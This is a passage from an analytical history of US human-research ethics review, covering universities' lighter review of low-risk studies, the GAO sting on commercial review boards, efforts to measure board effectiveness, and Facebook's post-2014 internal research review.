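While stem cell scientists were adding committees, many universities were trying to reduce the review they already had. The form for a Federalwide Assurance had a box that an institution could tick to apply the federal rules to all its research, whoever funded it. Universities that stopped ticking it called this "unchecking the box". They still had to follow the Common Rule for federally funded studies but could design their own review for other studies, unless another law or a contract applied.

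Zachary Schrag, the historian who argued against review in the social sciences, counted 162 colleges and universities that unchecked the box between 2006 and 2010. By 2013, 37 per cent of research organisations had unchecked it completely, according to *Experts* (2013), a report in IRB Advisor, a trade newsletter for review boards. Another 32 per cent still promised to follow the Common Rule, but not the additional federal rules for pregnant women, prisoners and children. In 2011 the University of Southern California (USC) started the Flexibility Coalition to share alternative procedures. More than 50 organisations joined, including the main accreditor of American review programmes.

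Most of the alternatives reduced paperwork for low-risk studies. Stanford let about 1,000 non-medical studies renew after three years instead of every year. Between renewals, its staff audited studies at random, asking for the last three signed consent forms and the source of funding. Stanford also cut the application for studying existing medical records from 22 pages to six. Aurora Health Care, a hospital group in Milwaukee, created a fast review for trainee doctors studying old records. At the University of Michigan, new exemptions and two-year approvals affected 38 per cent of the projects that went to the social and behavioural board, according to *Balancing act*.

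Susan Rose, who ran USC's office for protecting research participants, said that before USC unchecked the box, a researcher had to report it if a participant got dry eyes from answering a questionnaire on a screen. She called unchecking the box "a life changer" because boards could now give more attention to risky studies. But USC had not measured how much time the change saved.

These universities promised "equivalent protections" for studies outside the federal rules. The University of Southern California's *Flexibility Policy* (2018) shows how broad that phrase can be. It applies only to studies with no more than minimal risk, defined as the risk people meet in daily life or routine examinations. It excludes clinical interventions, anything regulated by the FDA, and any study for which the reviewer thinks informed consent is necessary. Studies that qualify need no continuing review, though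 the university checks a sample each year to confirm that they are still low-risk and have not acquired funding. The policy also drops the requirement for parents' consent to minimal-risk, anonymous research with children. That may be reasonable for an anonymous survey about homework, but some parents might not consider the protection equivalent.

### Whether harms or complaints changed

None of these institutions reported counts of harms or complaints before and after the change. Rose said that no researcher at USC had broken the duty to report new federal funding, which is a sign of compliance but says nothing about participants' welfare. Even a university that kept careful count would have difficulty learning much, because serious harm in minimal-risk research is rare. Suppose that one study in 1,000 leads to a serious complaint under the old rules, and that looser review doubles the rate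 to two in 1,000. The chance that a university with 1,000 studies receives no serious complaint is

under the old rules: (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 37 per cent

under looser review: (1 − 0.002)^1000 ≈ 14 per cent.

A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the change was safe. Several universities would have to pool their figures over several years to detect even a doubling.

The universities that experimented could easily have produced better evidence. Stanford, for instance, could have kept the annual form for a random half of its 1,000 studies and audited both halves in the same way. Finding no more problems in the studies without the form would have been good evidence that the form was a ritual. Without such a comparison, any improvement might reflect which institutions chose to change rather than the change itself. Accredited organisations were more likely than others to have unchecked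 the box, so the universities that experimented may have been better run to begin with.

The stem cell committees and Ross's board also lack a comparison group, but some conclusions do not need one. Survey teams began to hand out medicine after the ministries had made their demands and the firm had resisted, so there is little doubt that the demands caused the change. Stanford's researchers clearly filled in fewer forms. These cases show that review bodies can adapt their procedures to the work. They are much weaker evidence that participants were safer as a result. They are weaker still as evidence about organisations with no legal duties, because the firm and the universities all had staff who applied the Common Rule to federally funded studies and could use the same training on the rest.

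### The 2014 argument against extending the rule

In July 2011 HHS proposed to end this freedom. Any American institution that received money from a Common Rule agency for research with human participants would have had to apply the rule to all such research, whoever funded it. The proposal was appealing because a participant's risk does not depend on who pays for the study.

A National Academies panel opposed the extension in the National Research Council's *Improving the IRB Process* (2014). It recommended keeping the rule's existing reach, mainly to support institutions that were trying to cut unnecessary burdens. The extension would have prevented institutions from unchecking the box and ended these experiments. The panel also noted that officials had generally rejected earlier calls to cover all research in the country because they considered this beyond their powers. The government's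 authority in this area rests largely on its power to attach conditions to the money it spends.

The panel, chaired by the psychologist Susan Fiske, represented the behavioural and social sciences, so its argument is fairly persuasive for surveys and classroom studies. It is less persuasive for privately funded medical experiments outside the FDA's rules, where a university's freedom to design its own review could matter much more to participants. The panel could instead have recommended extending the rule only to riskier studies. It also had no data on whether participants were as safe as before in studies with looser review. The 2011 proposal would have tightened the rules for universities but not covered most corporate experiments, because it would not have applied to companies that took no federal research money.

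### What the revised Common Rule adopted

HHS and the other agencies finished revising the Common Rule in January 2017, and most of the changes took effect two years later. The revision made some of the universities' practices national policy but left out other proposals from the same debate.

| Practice or proposal | In the revised rule |
|---|---|
| Universities ended or spaced out yearly reviews of minimal-risk studies | Most such studies no longer need them |
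| Universities created extra exemptions for harmless studies | A new exemption for brief, harmless behavioural experiments with adults who agree to them |
| Some universities declared that oral history needed no review | An explicit exclusion for oral history |
| The 2014 panel wanted an "excused" category that researchers could register and start within a week | No such category, though the wider exemptions cover some of the same work |
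| HHS suggested in 2011 that every institution must offer a way to appeal | No right of appeal |
| HHS proposed in 2011 to cover all research at federally funded institutions | No extension |

The coalition cannot take all the credit for the first three rows, because HHS began considering looser rules for low-risk research the same year the coalition started. In *A New Day for Human Subjects Research Participation*, Fiske wrote that after a decade of chairing an IRB she had greeted the government's 2011 proposals with "gratitude for rescue from overload".

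The revision reduced local freedom in one respect, by requiring most federally funded studies that involve several American institutions to use a single board, which the 2014 panel had also supported. The National Research Council cited a survey in which board chairs judged the same procedures for children very differently. A magnetic resonance scan of the brain or body, without sedation, was rated as minimal risk by 48 per cent and as well above that level by 17 per cent. Such differences are hard to defend as adaptation to local conditions, because the scan is the same everywhere. In cancer research, a central board had cut the time to initial approval by 44 per cent and the cost by 39 per cent compared with local review. The study that found this had a comparison group, but it measured efficiency rather than the protection of participants.

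Schrag complained in IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill* (2017) that the revision had dropped the plan for appeals and gave researchers who still needed review "little protection from arbitrariness and inconsistency". He said even the 2011 proposals had included nothing to make boards base decisions on evidence or share what they learned with one another. He wanted to let researchers decide for themselves whether their projects were exempt. The anthropologist Richard Shweder was more hopeful. He told IRB Advisor (2017) that the government had in effect invited universities to work out how to handle research that had no federal funding.

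Schrag expected the revision to abolish the box. But *Surprise! "Checking the Box" Is Still an Option on the Federalwide Assurance*, from the commercial review company Advarra, reported that institutions could still tick it, so each one could choose how far to extend the federal rules. The University of Arizona's *Flexible Guidance* (2020) still limited the university's assurance to federally supported research and set out a more flexible review for other research.

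## Tests of required review and proposals to loosen it, 2009 to 2026

While universities were trying out lighter review for low-risk studies, congressional investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested whether boards would stop a dangerous study. Between January 2008 and March 2009, they posed as a medical device company and, separately, as a review board. Kutz (2009) reported the results in *Human Subjects Research* to a House subcommittee that had asked whether commercial boards could be manipulated.

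### A fictitious gel and three real boards

The company wanted to test Adhesiabloc, a gel to help women heal after surgery. The investigators had modelled it on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*. The gel matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices, which normally need both the agency's permission and a board's approval for a trial. The investigators wrote a vague plan from material on the internet and forged a CV and a medical licence for their researcher. They sent the plan to three commercial boards.

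Coast IRB in Colorado Springs approved the plan 7–0 after its members asked for and received a consent form that a fifth-grader could read. According to the minutes, the gel was "probably very safe" and no risk assessment was required. This was because the members had accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. Nobody at Coast checked the FDA's online database or asked for proof of the animal tests mentioned in the plan.

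The other two boards rejected the plan. *Sting Operation Exposes Gaps in Oversight of Human Experiments* (2012) names them as Argus IRB in Arizona and Fox IRB in Illinois. The manager of one worried that the gel could cause infection. A member of the other, who reported 15 years' experience there, called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators could not answer the boards' technical questions and withdrew.

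The fake review board had a website, a mailbox and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!", and a real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial of invasive surgery. The trial was privately funded and used no FDA-regulated product, so the board could have approved the site without registering with any federal agency. HHS also accepted an assurance from the fake device company that named the fake board as its reviewer. The law required HHS to consider whether the board was adequate, but three employees were handling about 600 registrations and assurances a month. Officials told Kutz that they would not consider closer checks worthwhile even with more resources.

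Coast agreed to take no new FDA-regulated studies, and in April 2009 it announced that it would close, as Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported. "We were mistaken despite the best of intentions," it said in a statement that ProPublica quoted. It also accused GAO of mail and wire fraud, and told BioWorld that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm. Even if true, this would not show that Coast reviewed trials carefully, because a careless board could have had the same record by luck.

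The test showed that a properly registered board could approve a dangerous study after a full meeting, but not how many boards would. The investigators picked three boards with less burdensome initial paperwork, which may have led them to laxer ones. Even if they had picked the three at random, one approval would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. They tested no university boards, so the result does not show that commercial boards are worse. The other two commercial boards did what they were supposed to do, under the same rules and with the same financial interest in pleasing a client.

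None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence. The two careful boards saw that the plan was bad but did not notice that the researcher did not exist. They could not have protected anyone, because a company needs only one board's approval and Coast had given it.

### What researchers had measured

Most research on ethics boards did not address how typical Coast was. In 2008 Coleman and Bouësseau warned in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working* that audits and accreditation examine a committee's structure and process, and so cannot establish whether it protects people. In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady published a systematic review of 43 studies of American boards, none of which had measured effectiveness.

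Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) searched more widely in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*. They screened 4,234 titles from around the world and kept 198 studies published between 1979 and 2014. About three-quarters of these examined administrative processes, and just over half reported the views of committee members. Only seven studied research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of committees' decisions, but none gave these terms a measurable definition. The search found no controlled trial of ethics review, randomised or otherwise.

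One of the few studies to follow projects over time traced those that one British committee had approved between 1970 and 1978. It found that researchers had completed 43 per cent of them and abandoned 20 per cent. Like the usual measures of ethics review, these figures do not show whether the committee's work left any patient better off.

### Why protection is hard to measure

At a federal webinar, OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), Luke Gelinas, who chairs a board at the review company Advarra, explained why it is difficult to judge a board by counting injuries. A board can reduce risk but not remove it, so some participants will be harmed even if it does its job well, and some will be unhurt even if it does its job badly. Participants also cannot easily tell who caused a problem. If someone leaves a consent interview confused, the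 board may have approved a poor form, or a researcher may have explained a good one badly.

In *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015), David Resnik proposed collecting the missing data on what happened to participants' welfare and rights. He argued that more studies of boards' membership, speed and consistency would not help without these data. He suggested randomised controlled trials, or prospective cohort studies in which researchers would follow research projects from the time of review and record the outcomes.

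A trial of this kind could not leave federally funded drug studies unreviewed, since that would be illegal. It could assign studies at random to two lawful kinds of review, such as a board's usual procedure and the same procedure with an added safety specialist. The number of studies needed in each group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance, is roughly

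n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of studies with a serious preventable injury under each kind of review. If better review cut that proportion from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the trial would need about 2,300 studies in each group. If such injuries were ten times rarer, it would need about 23,000 in each. By GAO's count, a little over 21,000 registered clinical studies were recruiting in the whole United States in October 2022.

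The trial would be much easier if it measured a more common outcome. Suppose it measured whether participants understood the main risk of their study, and better review raised the proportion who did from 60 to 70 per cent. By the same formula, the trial would need about 350 participants in each group, or somewhat more in practice because people in the same study read the same form. Understanding is only part of protection, but the law already requires boards to secure it.

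A cohort study would be simpler to organise because nobody would have to change how they work, but boards review different kinds of research. A board at a cancer hospital would see more deaths than one at a teachers' college, so researchers would have to separate the effect of each board's decisions from the danger of the studies sent to it.

### AEREO and the 2023 report

The AEREO consortium, which says it began in May 2018, brings together people who run review programmes and people who study them. One of its projects is a system of "precedent" through which boards could learn from each other's reasoning on similar cases. The local precedents Stark observed had stayed inside each university. A shared collection could make decisions more consistent and would let outsiders see and criticise the reasons for them, but it could also spread one board's mistake to hundreds of others.

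In 2020 three senators asked GAO to examine the boards, and its 2023 report described a federal inspection system that had become very small. OHRP had inspected an average of seven boards a year since 2010, while more than 1,600 organisations ran boards that reviewed research supported by HHS. At that rate, OHRP would inspect the average organisation about once every 230 years. The FDA carried out 133 inspections a year. Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA required eight boards to stop or limit some of their work, while OHRP, which by Babb's account had once pushed universities into hiring compliance staff, imposed no restrictions.

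The agencies chose which boards to inspect partly by how many studies each reviewed, but GAO found many of those numbers unreliable. Ninety-six organisations, which ran 301 boards between them, had each entered the same figures for all of their own boards. One organisation with eight boards had reported their combined total for each one.

GAO recommended better data, an annual assessment of whether the agencies were inspecting enough boards, and a meeting of interested parties on how to measure effectiveness. It suggested that boards could review mock protocols containing known ethical problems, which would be a larger and more open version of the Adhesiabloc test. If 200 boards of different kinds reviewed the same flawed plan, researchers could compare them fairly, though boards that knew they were being tested might read more carefully than usual.

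### The official response and the 2025 cuts

HHS accepted the recommendations and asked its Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) for advice. SACHRP (2023) suggested that a good board has well-trained members who deliberate carefully, protect participants and avoid needless burdens on researchers. It wanted more inspections, accreditation and training in the short term, but admitted that these were only proxies for effectiveness and called for grants to find better measures. The committee said that if accreditation were compulsory, many small colleges could not afford it and might have to close their boards.

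The 2024 webinar compared four approaches: monitoring studies after approval, accreditation and peer review, asking participants about their experience, and judging the quality of boards' deliberations. The evidence for accreditation was a survey in which 73 per cent of respondents thought it had strengthened the protection of participants. The accrediting body had approached 253 administrators of accredited programmes, and 103 responded. All 103 worked for organisations that had chosen to pay for accreditation.

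HHS adopted none of the four as a national measure. GAO still closed its recommendation as "implemented" because the agencies had consulted widely. This was defensible, since GAO had asked them to adopt new measures only "as appropriate". But after 25 years of official calls for a way to measure whether review works, the government had met its obligation through consultation alone. Earlier, while revising the Common Rule, HHS had considered a more concrete idea, a central database of injuries and other adverse events in research. That idea also failed, and many commenters doubted that figures from such different studies would mean much.

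Staff cuts in 2025 then slowed the rest of the work. OHRP had employed about 21 people, three or four of whom handled compliance. In December 2025 the agency told GAO that the cuts had impeded its attempt to correct the data on boards, and HHS expected them to affect the new method of choosing which boards to inspect. Neither statement included an estimate of the delay.

The FDA made more progress. It calculated that visiting every board once in five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times what it could manage. It also found that independent boards reviewed around half of the clinical research it regulated but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each high-volume independent board at least every five years, and is exploring whether artificial intelligence could help it do more inspections.

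### The growth of commercial boards

The FDA's new priority reflects a large change in who reviews drug research. Independent boards are only 2 per cent of American boards, but GAO found that the share of investigational drug research they review rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021. Investigators supply these data voluntarily, and the pandemic may have reduced the work of university boards in 2020 and 2021. But the share was already rising before then, and a second method gave a similar increase, from 28 to 53 per cent.

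Drug companies were paying for more trials and wanted quick answers. In a small sample that GAO did not treat as representative, two independent boards took about three weeks to reach final approval and two boards at research institutions took about 18. Federal rules requiring a single board for studies at several institutions also favoured boards with experience of that work.

Private equity firms bought independent boards and merged them. By 2021 two companies, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92 per cent of the drug research that went to independent boards. Independent boards reviewed 48 per cent of all the investigational drug research in GAO's data, so the two companies reviewed about 44 per cent of the total. A bad habit at either company could therefore affect far more people than one at Coast, although the FDA can also watch two large companies more easily than dozens of small ones.

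Senator Warren's office (2023) argued that the private equity takeover had made conflicts of interest worse. A commercial board is paid by the company whose study it judges, and that company can choose another board next time. Some review companies also sell sponsors advice on designing trials, and their investors may own shares in the sponsors. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pressure for profit or speed could make these boards less attentive to participants. The experts offered no measurements of this effect, and several also credited the investors with better training and staffing.

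The Institute for Progress argues the opposite, that commercial boards are the independent ones. A university board judges colleagues who bring in grants, and its members may depend on those colleagues for promotion. The institute's main example is the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died. The university and the lead researcher both had financial ties to a company that stood to gain from the therapy, and internal faculty made up most of the oversight bodies. Duke's board had a similar problem because two of its voting members were grants officials.

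Evidence on individual members supports the institute's doubts about universities. In a 2015 survey cited by GAO, 25 per cent of academic board members with conflicts of interest said they had voted on a study where they had a conflict, and 32 per cent did not always leave the room. Commercial boards commonly exclude sales staff, and some forbid members to own shares in the company. These rules address members' personal stakes, but the company as a whole still needs clients.

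The evidence from inspections is inconclusive. The FDA took official action after 7 per cent of its inspections of independent boards between 2010 and 2021, a higher rate than for university boards. However, the most common faults in its letters to boards of all kinds were poor minutes and missing written procedures. OHRP carried out no routine inspections of independent boards in that period, partly because its authority over them was unclear until 2018. It found violations in the first one it completed, in 2022.

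### What boards discuss

Direct observation provides better evidence of ritual than inspection records do. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Charles Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 per cent of reviews. But in half of the reviews they did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, although the Common Rule requires them to. In 21 per cent of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, the panels did not address ways to reduce the risk.

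Members who say nothing about a study's plan in a meeting may have read it beforehand and found nothing to query. But it would be surprising if the wording of consent forms needed discussion so much more often than the balance of risk and benefit. Forms are easy to correct in a meeting because every member can read them, including those with no scientific training, and the researcher can change the wording without redesigning the study. Coast's members likewise improved the reading level of a form describing a gel they had not examined.

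The panels also often criticised the scientific design. Many researchers think boards shouldn't judge design, which is a reasonable objection when a funder's experts have already approved it. But a board has to judge scientific merit to some extent, because it is hard to justify exposing people to risk in a study too badly designed to produce useful results. The board that asked for Adhesiabloc's animal results, for example, was asking a scientific question to protect patients.

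Reviewers may also keep finding faults after the serious ones are gone. In an experiment by David Levari and colleagues, people acting as a review board judged a series of invented proposals. As the experimenters reduced the number of unethical proposals, the reviewers kept rejecting about the same proportion because their idea of what was unethical had widened. If real boards do this, they could keep requesting about as many changes however careful researchers became.

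### Free choice of board

The Institute for Progress proposes letting every federally funded researcher choose an ethics board. A university would have to accept the decision of any qualified board, and could refuse to host the study only for reasons such as a lack of staff or facilities. Researchers would pay the board's fee from their grants, where they could see it, instead of through the university's overheads. The institute also suggests that agencies could limit the choice to accredited boards.

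Its case rests mainly on delay. One researcher waited two and a half years for permission to use samples already stored in a biobank. When the Institute for Progress described the study to an independent board, the board said the study would almost certainly be exempt, and quoted a price of $1,105 and a wait of about seven days. In a trial comparing flu vaccines, hospitals that handed review to a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days at the others. The biobank case may be extreme, since it came from interviews with frustrated researchers, but the vaccine trial had a comparison group. When a study leads to a better treatment, patients can also die because it was delayed, and those patients never appear in a board's files.

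Competition could still reward the wrong thing. Researchers choose the board, while participants bear the risk and have no say. A researcher can easily compare fees and speed, but nobody has a good measure of protection to put beside them. Free choice also matters after a refusal. Suppose one board in ten would pass a certain unsafe study. A researcher who must use a single board has a 10 per cent chance of getting approval, whereas one who can try five boards in turn has a chance of

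1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the boards decide separately and that the researcher fixes nothing between attempts. A rule requiring researchers to disclose earlier refusals would remove much of the danger. Two boards refused Adhesiabloc, and Coast could have learned a lot from their reasons.

The institute replies that careless review is a bad strategy, because a failed federal audit could put a board out of business. Coast did close, but only after Congress's own investigators carried out an elaborate deception. The institute also calls for more spot checks by HHS, yet elsewhere in the same proposal it rejects reforms that depend on closer federal monitoring, arguing that the government lacks the capacity. More spot checks would require some of that capacity too, and OHRP has since lost staff. However, a few large companies do most of the work, so inspectors could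 cover most of it by visiting only those companies.

It also argues that there is no evidence that university boards are ethically superior. This is true, but there is also no evidence that they are inferior. Before giving every researcher a choice, HHS could allow it at some universities and compare approval times and participants' understanding and injuries with those at the rest.

### The Mudd Code

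Other critics would keep the local boards and change how they behave. *Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) proposed ten principles called the Mudd Code. Boards would record their meetings for public viewing, identify reviewers by name and finish within about three weeks. They would have to justify each demand by one of the Belmont Report's three principles. They would weigh risk against the value of the research rather than try to eliminate risk, and would not reopen scientific questions that other experts had settled. Every board would include a science advocate to argue for the benefits of each study.

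The four researchers drew on their own experience. One of them, Peggy Mason, studies a woman named Kim who cannot feel touch or pain. Kim, a law graduate, wanted scientific papers to use her name, but a review board insisted on calling her "AA". Mason also lost the chance to study students struck by lightning on a hiking trip, because approval did not come before they left campus. Evan Morris, another of the four, told Yale's board that his laboratory had a new scanner, and a member advised him which committee to consult if he ever replaced a different kind of scanner.

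Like Beecher's examples, these cases cannot show how common the problem is. Kim's case is the most persuasive, since the board overrode a competent adult's considered wish in the name of protecting her. On 5 March 2026 the Academic Freedom Alliance endorsed the code and urged universities to adopt it (*AFA Releases Guidance Statement on Institutional Review Boards*, 2026). The endorsement adds more publicity than independent support, because Morris chaired the committee that drafted it and the code's other three authors were members.

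Some of the principles could make it harder for review to become ritual. Reviewers who have to sign each request and explain which ethical principle it serves may make fewer trivial ones, such as corrections to punctuation. Recordings would let outsiders judge a board's reasoning, as the transcripts did at Johns Hopkins. But public meetings could expose unpublished ideas or commercial secrets, and junior academics might hesitate to criticise a powerful colleague's study under their own names. Naming a principle could also become a new formality, since boards can label almost any change to a consent form "autonomy".

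The ban on reopening scientific questions carries more risk. In the Hopkins study that killed Ellen Roche, somebody needed to ask what was already known about inhaling hexamethonium. A board that left all such questions to earlier reviewers would have to trust that they had looked for dangers to participants as well as flaws in the method. The code allows boards to identify major risks, so the ban's effect would depend largely on how a university distinguished those risks from scientific questions.

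Under the code, boards should publish yearly statistics, such as the time to approval, the numbers of submissions and approvals, and the average number of revisions. These measure activity or efficiency rather than participants' safety. At little cost, a university could also survey a sample of participants each year about what they had understood and whether anything had gone wrong.

### Checking studies after they begin

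Free choice and the Mudd Code both focus on the decision before a study starts, although many injuries come from what researchers do afterwards. Kutz described a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 during a trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea and other symptoms. The review board could have made sure in advance that participants knew the risks, but it did not. The lead researcher had also repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man with no licence to practise medicine in the United States, which no reviewer would have found in the plan.

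Some boards already look for such problems. Ten of the 11 in GAO's sample arranged a visit when they received a complaint or had another reason for concern. Four of the five attached to research institutions also made routine visits, compared with two of the six independent boards. Two of the others said they relied on the company sponsoring the study to report violations. Local boards may therefore have an advantage in making routine visits, and researchers who chose a distant board might lose it unless their university kept up the visits itself.

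Retrospective review would go further by replacing advance approval with later checks for some research. A researcher would register a low-risk study, begin it, and possibly face an audit of the consent forms and participants' experiences. The "excused" category that a National Academies panel proposed in 2014 would have come close to this. Because the auditor would examine the study as it was carried out, a researcher could no longer satisfy the reviewer with a well-written application and then do something else. Harmless projects would also start sooner.

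But an audit comes too late for the first person harmed. That may be acceptable for an anonymous questionnaire, but it would not be for Adhesiabloc, where the first patient could have developed a serious infection. Researchers would also decide for themselves whether their work was low-risk, and those with the poorest judgement would be most likely to get it wrong. Someone else could catch the obvious mistakes by quickly checking the registration. Penn State combines the two approaches in a programme where a quality team advises researchers on consent, data and unexpected events before they enrol anyone. Rachel Lally, who described the programme at the OHRP and FDA webinar, thought that monitoring after approval could probably help measure a board's effectiveness, but only at universities willing to pay for it.

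## Company review of research on users after Facebook's 2014 experiment

None of these proposals would have affected a company that experiments on its own customers with its own money. Facebook ran its best-known experiment of this kind for a week in January 2012. It became widely known in June 2014, when Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University. They had tested whether moods spread between people who only read each other's posts, an effect called emotional contagion. In July the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, warned in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

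### What Facebook changed, and how much it mattered

The experiment involved 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software classed their friends' posts as positive or negative if they contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. Facebook hid some positive posts from one group's News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that users see, and some negative posts from another's. Each emotional post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden each time a user viewed the feed, depending on the user. People could still find the post on the friend's page, and no researcher read the text.

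Each group had a control group that lost a similar share of posts at random. Positive words appeared in 46.8 per cent of posts, so a person who lost a tenth of the positive posts lost 4.68 per cent of the feed, and the matching control lost the same percentage. Because both feeds were shortened equally, any difference between the two groups would come from the kind of post that was missing.

Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own writing fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect and was about as weak. In a post that NetFamilyNews (2014) quoted, Kramer put the result at one fewer emotional word per thousand. The roughly 620,000 people who posted that week wrote 122 million words, or about 197 each, so the largest effect was about

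197 × 0.001 ≈ 0.2 words per person,

or one positive word for every five people. That makes serious harm to the average user unlikely. But the researchers counted words and did not measure how anyone felt, and a tiny average could conceal a larger effect on a few people who were already depressed. Critics also objected to the lack of consent, which does not depend on the size of the effect.

### Why no outside board reviewed it

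The Common Rule did not apply to Facebook as a private company. Cornell's IRB decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. That was a generous reading, since the paper credits both Cornell researchers with helping to design the study. PNAS expects its authors to follow the Common Rule, but its editors judged the paper acceptable on the information they had. Susan Fiske, who handled the paper as editor, chaired the National Academies panel that in the same year opposed extending the rule. Polonetsky, Tene and Jerome (2015), in *Beyond the Common Rule*, warned that without some review of company research, academics could escape their own boards by "laundering" studies through a business.

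An IRB might well have approved the experiment. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. The Common Rule lets a board waive the usual consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, the research couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and participants get more information afterwards where appropriate. Within a month of publication, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued that a board could legitimately have approved the study. The board could still have told Facebook to inform the users afterwards.

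Facebook said at the time that it had a "strong internal review process", according to The Atlantic's *Everything we know about Facebook's secret mood manipulation experiment*. Nobody outside the company could check this. In October 2014 the company's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, conceded in *Research at Facebook* that the study would have benefited from review by a wider and more senior group. He announced new guidelines, a review panel and training.

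### The process Facebook built

Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva of Facebook described the resulting process in a law review article in 2016, and Jackman (2016) summarised it in *Research review at Facebook*. All new employees learned the company's rules on privacy and data access, and anyone who did research also took a course on the review programme. Before starting a project, an employee had to propose it to a research lead, an expert in the relevant field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve an ordinary product test, such as a change to the size or colour of a button.

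The lead sent a proposal to a group of five if it concerned a particular population, such as people of a certain age, or a deeply personal subject. Leads could also refer anything else that worried them. In 2014 Schroepfer had listed another trigger, collaboration with academics. Meyer (2014), in *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*, found this trigger hard to understand. It makes sense as a precaution against bad publicity, because academics publish their results, but their involvement is a poor indicator of the danger to users.

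The five reviewers weighed a project's benefits, such as a better product or a contribution to general knowledge, against risks such as insecure data or effects on vulnerable people. Consumerist's *Facebook Now Has An Internal Panel Reviewing Research On You* (2016) adds that the reviewers considered whether users would expect the company to use their data in the way proposed. They could consult experts inside or outside Facebook. Research began only when the whole group agreed that the benefits were clear and that the researchers had dealt with the possible harms.

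This review was voluntary but formally binding. It was stricter than an IRB in one respect, because any of the five reviewers could veto a study, whereas an IRB can approve one by majority vote.

### The argument for adaptability

Jackman wrote that Facebook had designed the programme to be flexible so that the company could keep learning. One argument for this flexibility is that a web company may finish a product test in less than the roughly three weeks that the faster boards in GAO's sample took to approve a study. Another is that most tests of buttons raise no ethical question, so a committee that read them all would have less time for work that needs fuller review, such as Jackman's example of a study of suicide prevention.

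But quick sorting makes the process depend heavily on the person who sorts. Suppose that 100 of a year's proposals contain a serious problem, that research leads refer 60 of them, and that the group fixes 54. The group has fixed 90 per cent of the problems it saw, but the process as a whole has fixed only 54 per cent. Although the sorting was sensible in principle, outsiders could not tell whether it worked, because Facebook's public account did not give the number of proposals, the share that leads referred, or the result of any check on those that leads approved alone.

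Adaptability also lets a company choose reviewers who understand its systems. An engineer reviewing the 2012 experiment might have suggested hiding at most a fifth of the emotional posts, and a lawyer might have asked whether any of the users were minors. An IRB can invite experts too, but they would have to learn how the News Feed worked. Schroepfer's 2014 panel included engineers. Jackman's 2016 description of the five-person group mentions research, ethics, law and policy but not engineering, and MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's rules for experimenting on you* adds communications to that list. Facebook declined to name the members, according to the Benton Institute, so nobody outside the company could check their qualifications or how much time they gave to the work.

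The argument is most attractive on long-range effects, which the Common Rule tells boards not to consider. A company's reviewers can ask what will happen if a test succeeds and the feature reaches everyone. Small design changes can have large effects. Polonetsky and colleagues report that when Facebook let users announce on their profiles that they were organ donors, more than 13,000 people signed up as donors in one day, over 21 times the daily average. Few would object to that result, but a company could use the same influence for worse purposes, and a review group could decide in advance which kinds of influence were unacceptable.

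Facebook's criteria were broad enough to cover such questions, but they also counted benefits to Facebook itself. Anna Lauren Hoffman (2016), in *Facebook has a new process for discussing ethics. But is it ethical?*, complained that the company had explained its procedure but hardly any of the values behind its decisions. Reviewers were to "consider how the research will improve our society, our community, and Facebook", with no guidance on what to do when those interests conflicted. Facebook could have answered part of this criticism by publishing a case in which it refused a profitable project, but its accounts of 2014 and 2016 did not include one.

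Finally, a company can correct its own rules quickly. Facebook announced a review process in 2014 and said it had improved the process by 2016, whereas the Common Rule went 26 years before its first major revision. *Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015) describes how Microsoft Research also developed, in stages, its own ethics framework and submission system for people who study the web. But a company with this freedom can also weaken its process without telling anyone. Outsiders could compare Facebook's two descriptions of its process, but not what reviewers did in 2014 and 2016.

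### What the critics wanted

Rey Junco, a professor at Iowa State University, told a 2016 meeting on research ethics, "You need someone on that review board who can't get fired." All five of Facebook's reviewers worked for the company, so using their individual vetoes depended on their willingness to annoy their employer. The lawyers Tene and Polonetsky acknowledged in *Beyond IRBs* that companies would find it hard to reproduce the independence of tenured professors. They also cited Curtis Naser's view that a body without an IRB's power to stop research is merely advisory. Facebook's rules gave its group that power, but the executives who granted it could take it back.

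University and commercial boards also have conflicts of interest, but they must include someone with no tie to the institution and keep minutes that a federal inspector can read. Some clients of Jim Ross's consulting firm had insisted on approval from the firm's board, but Facebook's users had no comparable way to demand review.

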